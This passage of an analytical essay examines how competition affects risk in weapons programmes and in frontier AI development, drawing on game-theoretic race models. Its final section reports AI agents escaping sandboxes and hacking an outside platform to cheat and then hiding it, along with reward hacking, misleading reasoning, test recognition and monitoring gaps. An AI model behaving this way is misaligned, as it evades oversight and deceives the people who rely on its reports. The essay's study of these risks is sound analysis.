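The rush probably made the work more dangerous, but safety had been poor before it began. The programme had about 500 people, limited access to foreign equipment, and scientists with little experience of such work. Iraq was also not racing in quite the usual sense, because Saddam believed that Israel already had every kind of unconventional weapon and wanted his own to deter Israel and Iran. The programme had a 1990 deadline because he expected to fight a war within months.

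Iraq had no known outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, but that is weak evidence that poor barriers and haste were not dangerous. Its small programme ran for only six to eight years before the 1991 war, while the expanded Soviet programme had 65,000 people and ran for nearly two decades. If both had stayed at full size throughout, the Soviet programme would have accumulated about 300 to 400 times as many person-years of work. Iraq's programme could have been many times more dangerous per worker and still have avoided a large accident by luck.

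Secrecy and fear affected what leaders could learn in both countries. In Iraq, Saddam gave organisations overlapping duties, so officials never knew when they might be dismissed or killed for a mistake. In 1991 Taha made scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed the programme. These conditions would have discouraged anyone from reporting a leak, even with no foreign rival. But governments often use a rival to justify secrecy, so competition can indirectly damage safety by giving officials a reason to punish openness.

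### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed an explanation of accidents that depends much less on what leaders want. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog article on the debate, he concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. As *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines these terms, the parts of an interactively complex system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and a change in one part of a tightly coupled system rapidly affects the rest. When a system has both properties, two or three small faults can combine and spread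 before the operators work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. For example, in 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Windscale fits normal accident theory fairly well, because stored energy, uneven heating and badly placed instruments combined to mislead the operators. Sverdlovsk does not fit, because anyone who worked at the plant could have predicted that it would leak if it ran without its filter. The R-16 missile was tightly coupled once it was fuelled, but the deaths were not inevitable, because Nedelin could have had the tanks drained.

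Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from near misses, and leaders who put safety first. They also found that people closest to a danger had the authority to act on it.

Dulac and colleagues think both sides are partly wrong. They consider Perrow too pessimistic because engineers can often make a system simpler or replace a dangerous material instead of adding more safety devices. But the reliability researchers chose fairly easy cases. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time, and the people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, unlike the scientists at Bikini and the early researchers at Camp Detrick.

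The researchers had also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather and lose little. In war the captain might have to launch anyway. Dulac and colleagues found no figures comparing accident rates in peace and war, but they point to the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. This contrast is probably the most useful part of the debate for judging competition, because a rival gives an operator more to lose by delaying, and being able to delay helps keep a dangerous operation safe.

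The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the reliability researchers, since the nuclear forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. But Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. A satellite had come into view while someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba.

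Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. No nuclear weapon went off by accident, and a defender of the reliability school could argue that this was the failure that mattered most. But in several of the close calls, individual common sense or luck seems to have prevented a disaster, and an organisation cannot count on either. The crisis also made mistakes more likely, because the forces were on high alert and using hurried arrangements. Competition left less time to notice a false alarm, though it did not create the weaknesses in the warning system.

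### Racing against rivals who were not racing

States and companies sometimes rush because they wrongly believe a rival is close behind, or is even trying to build the same technology. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2022 that the Americans made this mistake when they rushed to build the atomic bomb, and again with long-range missiles. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarizes the argument.

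In June 1942, Germany decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The American project consumed 0.4 per cent of US economic output in 1944.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later described the secret 1961 estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, and the United States had about forty. The American Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but other officials sidelined their objections. Soviet leaders were in a hurry too, as the R-16 shows, so each side was rushing partly because it thought the other had an advantage.

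One objection is that a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. The Bulletin's article itself says that American scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and a German monopoly would have been so dangerous that even a small chance of one might have justified the project. Belief in the missile gap is harder to defend, because there were dissenting estimates inside the government and the people who promoted the larger ones often stood to gain bigger budgets.

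These examples may also be unrepresentative, because anyone who looks for mistaken races will find them. American officials made the opposite mistake when they underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and biological programmes. Leaders evidently misjudge rivals in both directions, and nobody has counted a fair sample of these judgements to see which error is more common. It is also uncertain how much the mistakes affected what states built. The United States would probably have built long-range missiles eventually, though perhaps more slowly and in smaller numbers.

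Leaders who seem to accept a risk knowingly may still be mistaken about their rival. They may fully understand the danger of their own technology and accept it because they think they will otherwise be defeated. If the rival has given up, they are taking the risk unnecessarily.

Correcting the mistake may not stop the project either. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, and left the project. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but almost all stayed.

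## How competition can favour risk-taking and underestimated danger

Competition can make an accident more likely even when everyone in the race judges the danger correctly, because a careful developer may lose to a less careful one. It can also put unusually optimistic people in the lead, since someone who thinks a project is safe has less reason to delay it.

### Cutting safety knowingly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which every team understands the risk. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

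In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so every disaster in this model comes from a risk that was knowingly accepted.

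More hostility makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases having more teams does too. A larger μ makes it less likely, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on carelessness. The effect of information is harder to guess. The table applies the model's formulas to four cases.

| Teams | μ | e | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
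|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two hostile teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, take full precautions because a small cut in safety probably would not decide the race and would make their own victory more dangerous. Once both teams know each other's capability and their own, the leader can see how close its rival is. If the gap is narrow, the leader has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by undercutting it. If the gap is wide, the leader can still take full precautions, as both teams did without this information.

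Complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model. But the bottom row shows that when hostility is low and carelessness gives a large advantage, teams that know only their own capability take more risks than teams that know everyone's.

### When greater danger restrains a race

Many people expect that a large enough danger would eventually frighten competitors into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference in the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Suppose that launching the AI costs I, that it works with probability π and earns the winner V, and that a failure costs each side D. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

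- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether an actor or its rival launches, so it cancels out when the actor compares the two. Suppose launching costs 9 units and has a 90 per cent chance of success, and failure is a disaster in which each side loses 900 units. An actor would rather go first than let a rival do so if the prize is worth more than 10 units, but launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 110. If each side would lose 9,000 units instead, the 110-unit threshold would rise to 1,010, while the 10-unit threshold would stay the same. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

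The result depends on the strong assumption that if one side holds back, the other launches anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If holding back might mean that nobody launches, the cost of disaster does affect the decision. Tan describes a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's own result also changes if the winner must share the prize, or if the side that launches must post a deposit that it forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe.

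In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a race in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Greater danger deters the firms in this race because the leader can reduce the risk by pausing, and the follower also wants to avoid a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

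In a race of this kind, firms that wrongly think the risk is low will keep racing when better-informed firms would stop, which could be very harmful.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues comes from a difference in timing. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is just before they make their only decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can react, so openness makes breaking away less rewarding. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether competitors still have time to respond to what they learn.

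### More competitors and shared losses

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how competing firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, they shift resources towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

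Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous above the same critical number of firms.

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms have two reasons to go too fast. Arriving early improves a firm's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each firm counts only its own share of the losses its speed might cause. Gan considers a scenario in which three firms race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

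Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and adjusted the strength of the competition until the model reproduced the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparisons within the scenario are more informative. The chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent without the competition for the prize, and 33 per cent if the competition remained but each firm counted all the danger its own research added. Firms race as fast as they do in the scenario only because these two pressures multiply each other.

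Extra safety work achieves less in this model than it would if firms kept to their old speed, because they respond by racing faster. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. Publishing every discovery immediately would work much better, since no firm could then get ahead. But in practice publication takes time, and foreign rivals can read it too.

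Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's team disagree about some of the remedies. According to UChicago News, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a firm's value. Adding firms can also have a weaker effect than Bueno de Mesquita's team suggests. If each new firm brings its own danger, each may put a smaller share of its computing power into research once there are more than three firms, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

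None of these models measures how real developers behave. They are useful mainly for identifying which facts matter, above all whether a rival would go ahead if one side stopped, and whether each side could see that the other had stopped.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a simplified race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2.

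A winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected players with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to make more unsafe choices.

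Neither prediction held up. The main analysis covered 338 players, who chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. In the group facing a 10 per cent risk, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. Players were less careful when the risk was very low, but raising an already high risk had no measurable effect.

Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect barely reached statistical significance in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). The response to the opponent's last move also shrank, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), in a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Since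 the researchers had not planned to look for either pattern, another experiment should test both.

In this game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race faced no risk, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a catastrophe that everyone shares. It also cannot show that having a rival makes people less careful, because every player had one. But the players knew the exact odds and still chose the dangerous option more than half the time, as predicted by models in which competitors knowingly accept danger. People with only a few pounds at stake may, however, take risks that they would refuse in a real research laboratory.

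### Why the front-runner may be an optimist

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developers who care little about safety may be the first to build superintelligence, because ignoring safety is faster and easier. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Developers who sincerely believe the danger is small have the same advantage, even if they are not reckless.

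Suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and several developers estimate that risk independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The developer with the lowest estimate sees the least reason to wait, so it moves first.

| Developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 5% |
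|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 43% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 67% |

No developer in this example is biased, but when ten compete, the leader typically thinks the risk is less than half its true level. An outsider who surveyed all ten would correctly conclude that developers, as a group, judge the danger well. That would offer little reassurance, because the most optimistic developer determines when the technology arrives.

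Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extends the idea to any step that one member of a group can take on everybody's behalf. In one of the paper's calculations, the step's harm equals one standard deviation of the members' errors in estimating its value. With only four members, there is about an even chance that somebody will take the step, even though all of them want what is best for the group.

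One account suggests the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which by that account set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case also shows that people can act too readily because they exaggerate the danger of waiting, even if they don't underestimate the danger of the technology.

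A sensible bidder corrects for the winner's curse by bidding below their own estimate. Developers could similarly correct their estimates upwards. In the example, a developer that knew it had the lowest of ten estimates would need to add about 6 points. But developers rarely know one another's private estimates, and a company that corrected its own might lose to one that did not. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is acting for the common good, but in a race, the hope of winning gives people another reason not to look too hard for their own mistakes.

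The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticises this argument, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. A rule that stopped harmful initiatives would presumably have stopped many useful ones too. This objection is stronger for reversible steps than for a technology that could cause a disaster the first time it fails.

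The example also assumes that developers' errors are independent, but the errors will be similar if developers read the same research and rely on the same tests. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two developers' errors, the lowest of ten estimates would average 6.9 per cent instead of 3.8. The front-runner's estimate would be less unusual, but the group's average would be less reliable, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points instead of about 1.3. Before the Castle Bravo test, many of the planners shared the same wrong idea of where the fallout would go, so the error did not depend on an unusually optimistic person being in charge.

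Sharing evidence helps most when developers have made different mistakes, because the most optimistic developer can learn from the others what it has missed. If they have all made the same mistake, sharing will mostly reassure them. To find it, they would need a new kind of test or a reviewer who does not rely on the old tests.

Selection is probably weaker in races between states than this example suggests. With only two rivals, the lower of their estimates is about two points too low on average, and money or skill may decide who leads. A government could also select optimists within its own programme by giving the work to whoever promises the earliest results. The public record of the weapons programmes is too incomplete to show how often this happened.

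### The psychology of overconfidence

Selection can put an overconfident developer in the lead even if people are unbiased on average. Psychological biases may make the problem worse, but the evidence is poor for one of the most famous, the "illusion of control", in which people act as if they could influence pure chance. The psychologist Ellen Langer reported it in 1975. In one of her experiments, people who had chosen their lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96.

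Other researchers have had trouble repeating Langer's result. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), cites a 1995 article that reported four failed attempts to reproduce such findings. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances. Economists have also mostly failed to find the illusion, and *Click’n’Roll* reports no evidence of it in an experiment with real incentives. Langer's result is therefore a weak basis for claims about generals or company directors.

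People who have some control may overestimate or underestimate it. In *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes an experiment in which Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore varied how often a mouse click changed the colour of a screen. People whose clicks rarely or never worked overestimated their control, while those whose clicks worked 85 per cent of the time underestimated it. If this is right, people should overestimate their control most when they have the least, as they might with an unfamiliar technology. But researchers have challenged the data in some of Gino's other papers, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

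Moore and the economist Paul Healy proposed in 2008 that researchers separate three types of overconfidence. People overestimate themselves when they think they are better at something than they are. They overplace themselves when they wrongly think they are better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure that their answer is right. The CIA was overprecise about the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came before the earliest date the agency had thought possible. Wedum, the safety chief at Camp Detrick, overestimated what his division could do when he hoped to end laboratory infections.

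Overplacement, here a developer's mistaken belief that it is safer than its rival, may do the most damage in a race. Both rivals may believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. In Tan's model, this belief gives a developer an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by the gap it sees between its own chance of launching safely and its rival's. If the loss is 900 units, and the developer puts its own chance at 95 per cent and its rival's at 90 per cent, the extra reason is worth 45 units. A worse disaster makes the reason stronger, so the people most worried about the technology may be in the greatest hurry to build it.

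Overconfident beliefs may survive because they are sometimes advantageous. Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) models two individuals who each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly. An overconfident individual gets into some fights that it loses, but it also gets prizes that stronger, more cautious rivals never claim.

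In the simplest version of the model, overconfidence takes over the population when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the losses from a fight. Underconfidence does better when the prize is worth less than a third of those losses. Either bias grows as rivals become harder to judge, so Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations and with new technologies, provided the prize is large enough.

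The model shows that overconfidence could spread in this way, but not that it has done so among governments or companies. It also concerns confidence in one's strength against a rival, not confidence that a microbe will stay in its cabinet. By the model's logic, disasters that do much more harm than the prize is worth should favour caution, but only if overconfident competitors suffer them often enough to learn or drop out. When disasters are rare, a developer that underestimates the danger may beat its more careful rivals many times before anything goes wrong.

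## Frontier AI companies: competitive pressure and confidence in control

In the summer of 2026, two leading American AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

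The best-known incident involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A large group of them escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They did this to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had given them, and they concealed it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, Martin says OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology".

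Both companies had probably overestimated their containment, since a company is unlikely to run such a test behind a barrier it expects to fail, and both changed their arrangements afterwards. Neither Huamani nor Martin attributes the escapes to haste. As at Sverdlovsk, the failures alone do not show that competition made the work more dangerous.

### Rivals and investors

AI companies know more about their competitors than the weapons programmes did, because they can try each other's products on the day of release. But they cannot see each other's unreleased models. Huamani describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely with each other and trying to outpace Chinese companies, in a race that the Trump administration is keen to win.

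Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors. He accused them of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended its safety record.

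Coxon's evidence is narrower than his accusation. In an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had been there for only four months. But he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's models, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He also thought people in the industry sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. American officials had used the missile gap similarly.

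Investors add to the pressure. When Martin wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. The heads of the main American AI companies had just called for slower development, and AI stocks fell. Martin compares the two companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. Anthropic went ahead with its own, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company that is losing some of the allies who helped create it.

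There is less evidence about how this pressure affects the people who test the models. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. But OpenAI was also automating some of its testing, so the shorter reviews may not have been proportionally weaker.

### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

Each of the leading companies publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards that each level of danger requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board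 oversees their decisions.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). One weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions hold, at a time when it would have a commercial reason to decide that they do. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

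Anthropic has changed its position more. Its original policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. However, the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

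Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues in more detail that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

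The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the second, stricter standard only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
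| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clear, but it does not commit to doing so.

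Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, took a similar position in 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

These clauses are unusually direct evidence that the companies knowingly accept extra risk. Governments racing for a weapon seldom wrote down beforehand how much extra risk they would take if a rival did. The clauses' usefulness also depends on how much the companies know about each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and the builders of the atomic bomb were wrong about how close Germany was to having one.

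### Holding models back

After the escapes in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations, even though each had a close rival. Marshal Nedelin, by contrast, had kept his crew working after faults appeared. But the companies' pauses were partial and came while the escapes were causing a public stir. It is harder to know what either company would do if a delay looked likely to last a year.

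Many of the companies' own employees doubt that short delays will be enough. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

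The sources described two technical problems. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before it acted, but the most advanced models show less of this reasoning and sometimes give a misleading version of it.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The report relies on anonymous sources, and the most worried people are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist, so we can't tell from it what share of the staff agrees with them. But in the replies as Mills reports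 them, neither company disputed the account of the internal tests.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is a larger step than pausing some tests, because it holds back products that the company could sell. But by Anthropic's own argument, the pause deals with only part of the danger, because its staff can still use unreleased models.

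### What the tests measure

Anthropic's policy includes plans for systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, but the results of such tests can be easy to misread. A developer might, for example, put a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computer environment) and count how often it uses files or login details from outside. This would measure how often the model oversteps when it has an easy opportunity, but not how often it would overstep in ordinary use or how well a full-strength sandbox would hold.

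A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Coxon told Axios that it is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic expects to remain able to argue strongly that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it does not guarantee this, because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

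A model that recognises a test may behave just as well when it thinks nobody is testing it. If it also suspects a test during ordinary work, its good behaviour may well continue there. But the suspicion makes a reassuring result harder to check. If a model suspected a test in 96 out of 100 cases, only the other four would show how it acts without that suspicion. If it misbehaved one time in ten when it did not suspect a test, the testers would still have a 66 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those four. Anthrax spores cannot recognise a test, so the Army's laboratory at Dugway had a simpler version of this problem when it certified anthrax as dead after testing part of each batch.

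Cheating can also make a result misleading. OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed environment to cheat, and hid what they had done. A high score may mean that a model is good at a task, or only that it cheated.

Control also requires a company to know what its models are doing when it uses them internally. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

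Predicting what future models will do may be the hardest part. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its example, companies in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

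On 10 November, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a report dated the day before, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the statement to regulators concerns the direction of the company's research. Declaring the threshold met before the evidence is complete is the cautious choice, but it also means that Anthropic expects AI to advance at a speed with which the company has no experience.

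### What leaders say about their control

The people who run AI companies talk about catastrophe much more openly than the leaders of the weapons programmes did. In the prospectus it filed to sell shares, Anthropic warns that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Koopman (2026), in *Blackmail, deception and extinction*, counts 92 pages of risks, including AI systems that resist being shut down.

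Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is still fairly confident that people can manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation to that end.

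Some senior researchers sound less confident. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", citing an earlier essay by Amodei. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead also admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems with human values. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would make many current safety methods useless. At OpenAI, Altman strongly and publicly supported his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development.

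At first sight, these statements suggest that the leaders knowingly accept the risk. They say that AI could kill everyone and that competition makes the danger worse, yet they keep developing it. Anthropic has published the safeguards it thinks the industry needs, but says it cannot promise to adopt all of them alone.

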